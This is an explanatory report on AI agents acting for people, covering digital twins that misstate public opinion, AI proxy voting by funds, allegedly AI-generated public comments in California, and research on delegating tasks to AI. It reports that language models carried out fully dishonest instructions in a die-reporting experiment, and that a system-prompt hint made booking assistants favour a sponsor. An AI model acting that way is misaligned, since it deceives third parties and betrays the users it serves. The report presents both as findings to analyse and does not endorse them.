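The extra cost of $0.40 is too small to distinguish from zero, and the likely range runs from a saving of $0.60 to a cost of $1.30. The first ten markets alone showed an extra cost of $1.71, just large enough to distinguish from zero, while the next twenty showed a small saving. Sellers did raise their rates, but they also cut or dropped the fees, which helped everyone who would have paid them.

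The result also depended on how sellers set their fees. When the researchers replaced the model playing the sellers with one that followed an automatic pricing tool, most fees disappeared, with or without assistants. Sellers could also counter the assistants by making cancellation harder. Assistants normally cancelled the extra in time on 97 per cent of rentals, but on only 13 per cent when the seller required a telephone call.

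Real customers may fare differently. The simulated renters opened the fine print on 83 per cent of days, but tracking studies find that only 0.1 to 1 per cent of real shoppers open a licence agreement. Sellers have less reason to give up a fee that few people notice. In one variant, where renters did not read the terms and sellers kept their fees, people without assistants paid $5.60 a day more, although the uncertainty range included no change.

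## Predicting what people want: how accurate agents can misstate a population

In the examples so far, users told their agents what they wanted, honestly or not. When a city wants to know what its residents think of a proposed tram line, most of them will never fill in a form or come to a meeting. An AI agent could answer for each resident by predicting what they would say. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that such agents could bring the law closer to people's actual interests, whereas elected representatives act on what they believe those interests to be. But an agent's predictions are also beliefs, and they can be right about most individuals and still be wrong about what the majority wants.

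A digital twin is a model that uses data about a person to predict what that person would say or choose. The simplest kind is a language model whose prompt contains a few facts, such as the person's age, sex and education. A richer prompt also includes the person's answers to earlier surveys or the transcript of a long interview. Developers can also fine-tune a model on people's past choices, such as votes. To estimate public opinion, they ask a twin of each person in a sample the same question and count the answers. Companies such as Outset and Listen Labs already sell twins based on interviews, according to *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026).

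### Delegates and trustees

Scoring a prediction requires deciding what it should predict. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them his judgement, and betrayed them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. Political theorists call such a representative a trustee, and call one who does as the voters would do a delegate. A twin should predict what the person would say now if it is judged as a delegate, or what she would say after study and reflection if it is judged as a trustee.

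The delegate's standard is easy to check by asking the person represented. The nearest thing to a check on the trustee's standard is a deliberative poll, which James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. A representative sample of the public answers questions, studies and discusses the subject, and then answers again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) notes that average opinions often change substantially. The two standards can therefore give different results for the same population.

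Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the standards using 100 invented American voters. As a delegate, a model simply predicted each person's vote. As a trustee, it scored how well a yes or a no would serve that person in each of six five-year periods. In one version, the researchers combined the six scores as

value of a vote = *u*₀ + *αu*₁ + *α*²*u*₂ + *α*³*u*₃ + *α*⁴*u*₄ + *α*⁵*u*₅

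and cast the vote with the higher value. When *α* is close to one, the distant future counts almost as much as the present.

On issues that divide experts, taking the long view moved the votes towards each model's default, the answer it gave when it had no voter to represent. GPT-4o's agreement with its default rose from 63 to 83 per cent. Across the four models, agreement rose from 19 to 62 per cent for Republican voters and fell from 92 to 86 per cent for Democrats. Support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent.

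On issues where experts largely agree, such as limiting carbon emissions, the trustee votes usually moved towards the experts' view. Fulay and colleagues count this as a benefit. But the models' default answers matched the experts on all of these issues, so the experiment can't show whether the models worked out what was good for each voter or just substituted their own answer. The voters were also invented, so no one could ask them whether they would have agreed on reflection. Most other studies use the delegate's standard, under which predictions can at least be compared with real answers.

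### A false majority

Suppose 48 per cent of residents support the tram line. The system misreads 10 per cent of supporters as opponents and 15 per cent of opponents as supporters. Reported support is then

0.48 × 0.90 + 0.52 × 0.15 = 0.432 + 0.078 = 51 per cent

The predictions show the city a majority that does not exist, even though 87 per cent of them are correct (0.48 × 0.90 + 0.52 × 0.85).

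A bigger sample makes this worse. It reduces the sampling error, which comes from chance in who is sampled, but not the bias of three percentage points, so the result becomes more likely to fall on the wrong side of 50 per cent.

| People in the sample | Chance of a false majority if they answer themselves | Chance if the system answers for them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 73% |
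| 10,000 | Less than 0.01% | 98% |

The bias depends on the balance between the two kinds of mistake. If *s* is true support, *a* the share of supporters whom the system misreads and *b* the share of opponents whom it misreads, then

bias = (1 − *s*)*b* − *sa*

With *a* at 13 per cent and *b* at 12 per cent, the system would be almost as accurate as before, but the mistakes would cancel and it would report 48 per cent. Accuracy alone therefore only limits the bias. A system that is wrong about 13 per cent of people cannot misstate support by more than 13 points. The city could be confident of a majority if the system reported 70 per cent support for the tram, but not if it reported 51 per cent.

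### Men, women and school-leavers

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) looked for biases of this kind in three American presidential elections. The study used between 1,978 and 5,141 people per election who had told a national survey which of the two main candidates they voted for. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B predicted each person's vote from six facts: race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics. The models correctly predicted the votes of 80 to 86 per cent of individuals. Predictions this accurate can still misstate the overall result, as Claude's errors in the Democratic share of the vote show (in percentage points).

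| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | −2.6 | About 0 | −3.1 |
| Men | −8.5 | −9.4 | −10.6 |
| Women | +3.3 | +8.6 | +3.5 |
| No education beyond high school | −4.7 | −7.6 | −10.8 |

In 2016 the predicted total was almost exactly right because the errors for men and women cancelled out. A party that used these predictions to find out what men wanted would have been wrong by nine points. Claude predicted a gap between men and women about three times as large as the real one. When the researchers gave it only a voter's gender, it assigned every man to one candidate and every woman to the other.

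Taking a majority vote across five runs did not correct Claude's mistakes, because it gave the same answer in every run for more than 99 per cent of voters.

Changing the profile had mixed effects. In the 2020 data, leaving out gender cut Claude's largest gender error by 42 per cent, and leaving out education cut its largest education error by 64 per cent. But leaving out race moved its estimate of the Democratic share among Black voters from within one point of the truth to 18.5 points too low. The researchers also told Claude not to under-represent the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community. This raised its largest racial error in 2020 from 12.4 to 25.8 points, although that error was for Native American voters, and the sample included only 89 of them. Individual accuracy hardly changed in any of these tests, so a developer who tracked only that would have missed both the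 improvements and the harm.

The profiles did not include the party a voter identifies with, which would have made prediction much easier. But newspapers and researchers have published how each group voted in these elections, and the models may have learned those figures in training. No such figures would exist for a new question about a tram line.

### How accuracy erases minorities

Pursuing accuracy can itself produce such exaggerations, as Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, argue. Suppose a share *pᵢ* of a group holds opinion *i*, and a model that knows only the group gives that answer with probability *qᵢ*. Its chance of matching a random member is

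*p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + … + *pₙqₙ*

A model that predicts people's answers is right most often when it always gives the most common answer. In a group that splits 60 to 40, this approach is right 60 per cent of the time, while giving each answer as often as people do is right only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A developer who rewards correct predictions therefore rewards the model for ignoring the 40 per cent.

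This flattening can also create a false majority. Suppose 55 per cent of the city's residents live in the suburbs, where 60 per cent support the tram, and the rest live in the centre, where 20 per cent do. True support is 42 per cent. A model that always predicts each area's most common answer estimates support at 55 per cent, because it counts every suburban resident as a supporter. It predicts 69 per cent of residents' answers correctly. A model that reproduced each area's split, assigning answers to residents at random, would predict only 59 per cent correctly but would give the correct total.

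Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 and three Llama models questions about abortion and unauthorised immigrants. They described 395 types of American by sex, race, education and religion, and compared the models' answers with a 2020 survey. GPT-4 overstated agreement within groups. On abortion, more than 95 per cent of members gave the same answer in 40 per cent of the real groups and 80 per cent of GPT-4's. On immigration, this level of agreement occurred in 30 per cent of the real groups and nearly 100 per cent of GPT-4's. The true difference is probably larger, because the survey averaged only 16 people per group and small samples can make a group look more united than it is, as when a single respondent counts as a unanimous group.

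The total also depended on how much detail the researchers used to describe people. When the profile included sex, race and education, GPT-4's most common answer was that abortion should always be a woman's choice. When they added religion, the most common answer was that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. In a real survey, dividing the same people into smaller groups cannot change the total.

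These are old models and only two questions, but Claude's uniform answers about men and women suggest that the pattern persists in newer models. One remedy is to record the model's uncertainty, so that a voter with a 60 per cent chance of voting Democratic counts as 0.6 of a Democratic vote. Qi and colleagues tried a version of this by averaging repeated runs, but it changed Claude's group results by at most 1.5 points because the runs almost always agreed.

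### More facts about each person

Twins with more information should depend less on stereotypes. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a study in which an AI system interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, and a model then used each transcript to answer a survey of social attitudes as that person would. The twins matched people's answers 83 per cent as accurately as people matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. Twins given only demographic facts scored 74 per cent. If a person repeats 80 per cent of her answers, a score of 83 per cent means her twin matches about 66 per cent of her answers.

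Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They had each person's answers to more than 500 questions, and invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes. Their accuracy score is 100 per cent minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a percentage of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 83 per cent.

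| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

The twins were 75 per cent accurate, only 12 points better than random answers, which score 63 per cent. Compared with demographic facts alone, the hundreds of extra answers made the twins slightly better at telling people apart but did not reliably improve their accuracy. The average answer of all the twins was typically about as far from the human average as the average answer of ten randomly chosen people would be.

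The interview study found much higher correlations, partly because it used an easier test. It compared answers across questions for each person, and a twin can do well at that by giving popular answers. Peng and colleagues compared answers across people for each question, which tests whether the twins reproduce the differences between people. They also point out that the interview data are not public, so outsiders cannot check how far the interviews had already covered the test questions.

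A city could instead use real answers to correct the twins' totals. If it knew how often the system misread each side, it could work backwards from reported support:

true support = (reported support − *b*)/(1 − *a* − *b*) = (0.51 − 0.15)/0.75 = 48 per cent

But if it put *b* at 12 per cent instead of 15, the formula would give exactly 50 per cent. Measuring *b* to within three points requires answers from about 540 opponents, which means surveying more than 1,000 residents. A survey of that size would itself measure support for the tram to within about three points. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) found that a correction of this general kind removes most of the bias. With the best method tested, adding the simulated answers was as useful as adding 7 per cent more human respondents on average, and 14 per cent at most.

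### Choosing policies one at a time

Twins look more useful where the alternative is a party label. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis by Gudiño-Rosero (2026), studies software agents that would let citizens express a view on each policy instead of choosing a whole programme. In an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero and two colleagues fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then predicted the other half's choices from their demographics and political orientation.

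The best model was right 77 per cent of the time. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons with a rule that left-wing voters always prefer Lula's proposals and right-wing voters Bolsonaro's. When both proposals came from the same programme, the rule could not make a prediction, but the models were still right 65 to 77 per cent of the time, so they had evidently learned something about voters' preferences that a vote for a candidate does not record.

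The models also helped to extend small samples. The choices of 5 per cent of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the variation in the proposals' popularity among all 267. Adding the models' predictions for about 50 more volunteers raised that to around 75 per cent. When the sample included a quarter of the volunteers, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points. The test measures the proposals' relative popularity, so it does not show whether a proposal has 48 or 51 per cent support. All six models, which date from 2024 or earlier, also predicted liberals' choices better than conservatives' and graduates' better than non-graduates', so a system built on them would have served some of its principals better than others.

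### Sending an agent to the debate

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate for people who are absent. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. At intervals she sets, it looks through the open debates, joins those where it judges its notes sufficient, and writes an opinion in her name. Agents can also propose shared statements, and each agent ranks all the proposals. The site then picks a winner using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares every pair of statements. The user can edit anything her agent wrote, and the site recalculates the result.

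By May 2026, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 debates. The researchers compared the winning statements in ten debates with statements from nine other methods, such as having one model summarise all the opinions. Habermolt's method produced the statements that best represented the agents, though a model told to be specific produced more specific ones. Language models judged the statements, so the comparison does not show whether the users felt represented.

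The underlying models seem to have strongly influenced the agents' opinions. On a scale where identical texts score 1, opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. The size of the difference between notes and interviews is uncertain, because only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic and people who complete one may hold more unusual views.

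Users could correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 people whose agents ran on the site ever revised an opinion, even though the site sends a weekly email that highlights an action for review. Some users may have been content, and others may never have looked. Correcting an agent's notes also doesn't change its earlier contributions, so a user with a busy agent has to find and fix each one herself.

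Another part of Gudiño-Rosero's thesis simulates deliberation among politicians. The researchers built agents for Swiss members of parliament from their speeches, votes and other records between 2003 and 2023, and had agents from the same party debate twelve proposals that later went to a popular vote. Their statements often covered more of the views within a party than its official communications did, though mainly for parties of the left and centre. This is a fairly weak test, because parties have reasons to present a united front in official communications.

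None of this meets the trustee's standard, which requires agents to change their minds as people would. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested whether agents do so by comparing them with a 2017 deliberative poll in which South Koreans considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Agents built from the participants' survey records reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor its later changes. Debating in groups of six did not consistently bring the agents closer to the real panel than reflecting alone. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) found that discussion in simulated groups seldom changed an agent's initial preference, and that the outcome depended largely on whether the group decided by majority, median or unanimity.

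### Low turnout, polls and politicians

The city has no perfect alternative to AI predictions. Suppose true support for the tram is 48 per cent, and the city holds a vote in which 44 per cent of supporters but only 36 per cent of opponents take part. The tram wins with 53 per cent. If AI agents then vote for everyone who stayed at home, with the error rates from the earlier example, the result is 50.3 per cent, which is closer to true support but still gives the wrong winner.

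Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, tested such stand-ins with data from Aarau, a Swiss town whose residents voted on how to spend part of a public budget. The researchers removed voters who resembled typical abstainers, such as those with little interest in politics, and replaced them with AI agents. This restored part of the original outcome, and more than replacing random voters did. Yet the agents predicted individuals poorly. Their agreement with real ballots was only about 6 per cent on the researchers' measure, compared with 84.5 per cent for the two-way choice in American elections.

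The voting rule explains much of this contrast. Aarau used the method of equal shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they support. Cheap projects need few backers, so they tend to win regardless of who votes. Even with 80 per cent of voters missing and no AI agents, 84 per cent of the winning projects still won. A town worried about turnout may therefore gain more from a robust voting rule than from better predictions.

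Polls are biased too, because some kinds of people are less likely to answer. Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues found in 2018 that the typical error of American election polls was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what their stated margins of error implied. Claude's overall errors in the three elections were no larger. But the pollsters measured opinion before an election, while Claude predicted past votes from profiles that a human survey had already collected.

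Politicians can be much less accurate than either. Broockman and Skovron reported in 2018 that American state politicians of both parties greatly overestimated their constituents' support for conservative policies. An AI system with an error of three points would have been more accurate. Still, thousands of politicians make partly different mistakes, and voters can remove them, whereas twins that share a model can all err in the same direction in every district.

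Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, prefer to use AI to help people take part themselves. For the tram line, an assistant could summarise the plans and help residents put their objections into words, but leave the answer to them. This avoids the risk of misreading people who take part, but taking part still takes time, and people with none to spare would remain uncounted.

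## Acting in people's names: share votes, public comments and consent

An AI agent that correctly predicts a resident's view of the tram line may still have no right to state it for her. If she privately supports the tram and a campaign group's AI system sends the city a letter of support in her name without asking her, the letter gives her view accurately but without her authorisation. If she asks her own agent to object to the noise and it objects to the cost instead, she has authorised an objection, but the letter gives the wrong reason for it. Both letters are examples of misrepresentation, which is a statement or act in someone's name that does not match what they want or have authorised.

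The accurate letter can still do harm. She may have kept quiet because her employer opposes the tram. The letter also implies that she cared enough to write, which is part of what officials learn from public comments. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, argues in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that commenting used to take some effort, and if AI removes that effort, a mayor can no longer tell what matters to people.

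### Permission, instructions and recall

A person gives an agent authorisation by agreeing that it may act for her on some range of matters. Within that range she gives it instructions, which may be specific ("vote against this pay package") or standing ("vote against pay rises when profits fall"). She also needs some power of recall, meaning she can find out what the agent did, correct it and withdraw its authority.

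A client and her lawyer can settle all this in an afternoon, but a service with a million users usually gets its authorisation from a click on terms that few of them read. The click is evidence that they agreed, but it doesn't show what they understood. Recipients of the agent's statements also have to check them. A regulator that spent five minutes confirming each of 20,000 letters would need almost 1,700 hours.

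Instructions become vaguer as an agent takes on more decisions, because nobody can foresee them all. Recall also becomes weaker, because the agent acts faster than its user can review its work, and some acts are final. A shareholder who discovers a mistaken vote after the meeting can correct her agent for next year, but the company has already counted the vote.

### How funds vote for savers

A saver who invests in a fund authorises its manager to vote the fund's shares on directors, executive pay, mergers and shareholder proposals. She usually gives no instructions.

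Giving voting instructions would take an investor a lot of time. Suppose she has $10,000 in a fund that holds 500 companies, and each company puts ten questions to its shareholders a year. At one minute per question, she would spend 83 hours a year deciding how to vote shares worth an average of $20 per company.

Fund managers face thousands of such questions themselves, and many buy research and recommendations from proxy advisers. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis, had about 97 per cent of this market by 2024, according to Banking Dive. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management arm told clients that it would stop using outside advisers for votes at American companies and would instead use Proxy IQ, an AI tool it had built. The company described itself as the first major investment firm to stop using outside advisers entirely for its American votes.

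According to JPMorgan's memo, Proxy IQ will collect and analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. Banking Dive writes that the tool will "help make voting decisions", which leaves open who makes the final choice. Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, writes that the firm will rely "solely" on the AI platform. No outside adviser remains, but that doesn't mean the software casts the votes. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had earlier promised portfolio managers a bigger part in voting, which suggests that people will still decide at least some of the questions. JPMorgan has not disclosed how many, or how often they will depart from the tool's analysis.

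The savers had already left the voting to JPMorgan, so their authorisation has not changed, but they may have more reason to ask how it uses that authority. Torrenzano argues that JPMorgan has replaced two powerful gatekeepers with itself. An error in Proxy IQ could affect votes at thousands of meetings, although an error at one of the two dominant advisers could spread to many fund managers at once. If every large manager built a different tool, their mistakes might be less correlated than they are now.

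### Few savers choose

Pass-through voting lets savers direct the votes attached to their part of a fund. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have introduced versions of it. Savers generally choose a voting policy from a short menu instead of voting on individual questions. The options include policies that emphasise environmental and social issues and policies that follow religious principles. Proxy advisers design and administer many of these policies.

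Only 2 per cent of eligible savers took part in Vanguard's pilot. The other 98 per cent may have trusted Vanguard, disliked the menu, or never opened the letter. Vanguard kept its authority to vote on their behalf, but it could not tell from their silence what they wanted. The savers who took part are also a poor guide to the rest, because people who opt in probably have stronger views.

A standing instruction requires less attention from shareholders. In September 2025, American regulators approved a programme that lets individual shareholders choose to have their votes automatically follow the board's recommendations. A shareholder who signs up has clearly authorised every vote that follows. But she may never learn of a vote she would have opposed, and her votes benefit the board they are meant to hold to account.

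### An AI representative for each shareholder

In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), Fulay, Demir and colleagues propose giving each saver an AI agent that learns her preferences and predicts her vote on every proposal. She would answer questions when she joins and update her answers later. Some questions would be open-ended, so that the agent learns her reasons. The agent could then handle a preference that no menu offers, such as support for climate proposals except in the industry where she works.

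The fund would combine the predictions in proportion to each saver's investment. If saver *i* has invested *sᵢ*, her voting weight is

*vᵢ* = *sᵢ*/(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *sₙ*)

Let *πᵢ* be the predicted probability that she would support the proposal. The fund's estimate of support is the weighted sum

*v*₁*π*₁ + *v*₂*π*₂ + … + *vₙπₙ*

Suppose a fund has three savers with $60,000, $30,000 and $10,000 invested, and the model gives them a 40, 90 and 80 per cent chance of supporting a proposal. Support weighted by investment is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 59 per cent. Fulay and colleagues also allow the fund to round each prediction to a yes or a no first. The largest saver then counts as a no, and support falls to 40 per cent. In either case, they let the fund split its shares in proportion to support or cast them all with the majority.

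| Treatment of predictions | Estimated support | Shares cast in favour if the fund splits its vote | Shares cast in favour if it follows the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the probabilities | 59% | 59% | 100% |
| Round each to yes or no | 40% | 40% | 0% |

With the same three people and the same predictions, the fund can therefore vote anything from none to all of its shares for the proposal, depending on the rules. A saver who agrees to have an AI representative has not really decided how her vote will count unless she has also agreed to these rules.

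Fulay and colleagues hope that the agents will eventually predict how a saver would vote if she had much more time and knowledge. Such an agent would be less like a delegate and more like a trustee, so it would need a different authorisation from her. A saver who agrees that an agent may repeat her opinions has not agreed that it may overrule them because she would have thought otherwise if she knew more. The researchers recognise part of this difficulty and suggest that the agent could show her its reasoned conclusion and let her accept or reject it.

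For recall, they recommend notifying savers of each vote and the reasons for it, and letting them correct the agent. In the fund with 500 companies, the saver would receive about 14 notifications a day and would soon stop reading them. The agent could send only the surprising ones, but then she would depend on it to predict what would surprise her. The reasons are also of limited use, because a language model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with what determined its answer.

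The risks they discuss include less accurate predictions for some groups, unclear legal responsibility when an agent misstates a saver's wishes, and many agents acting the same way at once, as trading programs did in the "flash crash" of 2010. People who hand over every decision may also lose the habit of judging for themselves. Fulay and colleagues reply that small investors hardly take part now, so they have little influence to lose, and an agent that explains its votes might interest them in the issues. This is a good argument for trying the idea with share votes, but a weaker one for elections, where many more people already take part.

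The claim that the agents are "incorruptible" is too confident. An AI agent doesn't take bribes, but a hint in the system prompt made most of the flight-booking assistants in an earlier experiment favour a sponsor. A fund manager who chose the model and wrote its prompt could affect millions of votes without changing any saver's stated preferences.

The proposal is also untested. The closest alternative is an "investor assembly" of about 150 randomly selected shareholders, who would hear from experts, discuss the difficult trade-offs and write guidelines for the fund manager. Few savers would take part, and those who accepted the invitation might differ from the rest. But members could change one another's minds and explain their views to other savers, which is not possible with separate predictions. Fulay and colleagues accept this and present AI representatives as a possible complement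 to assemblies.

### Twenty thousand comments in Southern California

Unlike a fund, which knows who its savers are, a public agency that invites comments often knows only the names on the emails it receives.

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted seven to five against rules to discourage the sale of gas furnaces and water heaters. Items on its agenda usually attract a handful of comments, but the district had received more than 20,000 opposing these rules.

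The comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who hired it, is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. These facts come from a Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had approached more than half a million people in its database. That is about 25 people for each message submitted.

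The agency became suspicious, partly because one email thanked its executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. It contacted 172 of the people named on the comments. Five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it.

Five replies, three of them denials, are too few to estimate what share of the comments were false. The share among the 172 could be anywhere from 2 to 99 per cent, depending on how many of the 167 people who did not answer had approved their comments. To estimate it to within ten percentage points, the agency would have needed almost 100 replies. At the same response rate, it would have had to contact about 3,300 people, and the estimate would still be wrong if those who replied were unrepresentative. The agency drew no conclusion about the whole batch.

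Other evidence adds to the suspicion but doesn't show how many comments were sent without consent. QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026) reports that a campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, reached four more people on the list, and all four denied writing. Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, reports that several messages came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people, though a platform that sends letters for willing users could produce the same pattern. She also reports that two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had not written them. The emails were part of a campaign that involved CiviClick.

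CiviClick denies sending any email without consent. Clevinger also denies that the company used AI in the South Coast campaign, although it offers clients AI tools that personalise messages. The headline on the reprinted investigation calls the comments AI-generated, but according to the article it is not clear how the campaign used AI. In a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026), local governments that wanted a new law asserted that the consultant used AI to generate the emails and that "many" people had disowned them when the agency checked.

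Nobody can say how much the comments affected the vote either. People inside the agency thought the comments almost certainly influenced it, and Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform had made "the ultimate difference", though as a consultant he has a reason to exaggerate his success. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting worried about costs, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. The rules would have passed if two votes had changed, so even a modest influence could have been decisive.

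### The Bay Area and the calls for an investigation

The evidence that senders lacked permission is stronger in a smaller case in Northern California. The Common Sense Coalition, a project of a business group whose members include Chevron and Phillips 66, used a platform called Speak4 to send emails about pollution rules to the Bay Area's air regulator. The San Francisco Chronicle's *‘This was forged’* reported that ten people whose names were on such emails denied sending them. One of them, Anthony Clewis, said he felt as if someone had hacked him.

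| | Southern California | Bay Area |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | More than 20,000 | Dozens |
| People who deny writing | Three of the five who answered the agency, and four whom a campaigner reached | Ten |
| Platform advertises AI | Yes | Yes |
| AI wrote these emails | Alleged; CiviClick denies it | Alleged; the coalition denies it |
| Who attached the names without permission | Unknown | Unknown |

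The allegation about AI has been easy to overstate. The Los Angeles Times corrected an opinion column by Mary Nichols, a former chair of California's state air board, because it described the Bay Area coalition as using AI. The corrected column, *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments*, says only that Speak4 advertises AI.

For the people named on the emails, being asked first matters more than whether AI wrote them. Forged comments predate today's language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on net neutrality, and investigators later found that about 18 million were fake. One college student had sent millions of them. AI mainly makes it easy to word every comment differently, so officials can no longer spot a campaign by its repeated text.

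Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* describes how environmental groups, joined by 22 state and local officials, asked California's attorney general and local prosecutors to investigate both campaigns. In March 2026, Takemura reported that no formal investigation of the South Coast case had begun. By June, the agency had not concluded that AI wrote the comments, and it was considering requiring proof that a human had sent each one.

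The calls had a clearer result in the state legislature. A law signed on 30 September 2026 forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). People may still use AI for their own comments if they send no more than a person ordinarily would. Another law, signed in July, bars companies that employ lobbyists from sending messages to state officials in a real person's name without that person's consent. Lobbyists and lobbying firms were already subject to this rule, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1736* (2026). If, as CiviClick says, no AI was involved, the September law would not cover a campaign like the one in Southern California. The July law might not either, because an air district is a regional body.

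Checking authority can also burden honest people. Of the 172 people the South Coast agency contacted, two confirmed the comments sent in their names. At that rate, about 230 of the 20,000 comments would have remained if the agency had counted only confirmed ones. More people would presumably confirm if the request came within minutes of sending a comment, but those who are busy or wary of strange emails would still drop out. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that opposed the September law, pointed out that Californians may comment at local meetings under an alias, and that officials could hardly tell real comments from false ones without intruding on the people who wrote them.

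### When the principal wants the lie

Permission does not make a statement true. A resident might tell her agent to do whatever it takes to stop the tram, and the agent might write to the city that construction dust would endanger her asthmatic son, although she has no son. The agent would then have deceived the city, even though she authorised the letter and may be pleased with it.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this kind of delegation in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in Nature in 2025. They ran 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. Many of the experiments used a game in which people see a die roll, report the number and earn more for higher numbers. Honest reports average 3.5, and a person who lies as much as possible always reports a six.

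Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and about 95 per cent of them were honest. Others had a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how they instructed it. When people had to write explicit rules, such as "if the die shows a two, report a two", about 75 per cent stayed honest. When they set a goal on a scale between accuracy and profit, only 12 to 16 per cent chose full accuracy. Choosing examples for the machine to learn from also led to more requests to cheat than writing explicit rules did. The pattern held whether delegation was required or optional.

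This is likely because a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without stating it. Hidden action harms the principal in the usual principal-agent problem, but here she may prefer not to see what the agent does, because she can then tell herself or a court that she never asked for a false report.

The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or a language model. People did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. But human agents carried out fully dishonest instructions in roughly 25 to 40 per cent of cases, although obeying would have earned them more, while the models did so in about 60 to more than 90 per cent, depending on the model and the task. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

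Suppose 100,000 people ask for help with a false expense claim. If human assistants carry out 30 per cent of such requests and AI agents 90 per cent, replacing the humans raises the number of false claims from 30,000 to 90,000, even though no one has become more willing to cheat.

Warnings reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The most effective warning appeared in the user's message and explicitly forbade misreporting in the task at hand. General appeals to ethics were less effective. A provider cannot easily write a specific prohibition for every task people might delegate, and a user who wants to cheat will not add one.

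The difference between explicit rules and vague goals suggests another precaution. An agent could show the user each factual claim before sending it and ask her to confirm that it is true. The woman with no son would then have to approve the sentence about a son's asthma. She might still approve it, and honest users would have more to read, but the agent could no longer send the false claim without her having seen it.

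## What law, competition and audits can fix

A provider could easily add such a confirmation step to its agent, but the step would slow users down, and a rival without it might seem more convenient. Users cannot fix many of the failures in earlier sections alone, and providers likewise have little reason to fix them. The proposed remedies are legal duties for providers, more freedom for users to choose their agent, and checks made on behalf of all users.

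### What a human agent owes

American courts have long had rules about what an agent owes his principal, the person he acts for. The central one is the duty of loyalty, which requires him to put the principal's interests ahead of his own and those of third parties. He may not profit from a deal he makes for the principal, help the other side, compete with her, or use her confidential information for himself or anyone else (Kolt 2026, *Governing AI Agents*).

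Suppose a company sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and he finds them for $9,000. The duty of loyalty bars him from billing the company $10,000 and keeping the difference, even though the company was willing to pay that much. Riedl and Desai (2025) use this example in *AI Agents and the Law* to explain why the duty is useful to a principal. It covers everything the agent does for her, so she doesn't have to anticipate and forbid every trick.

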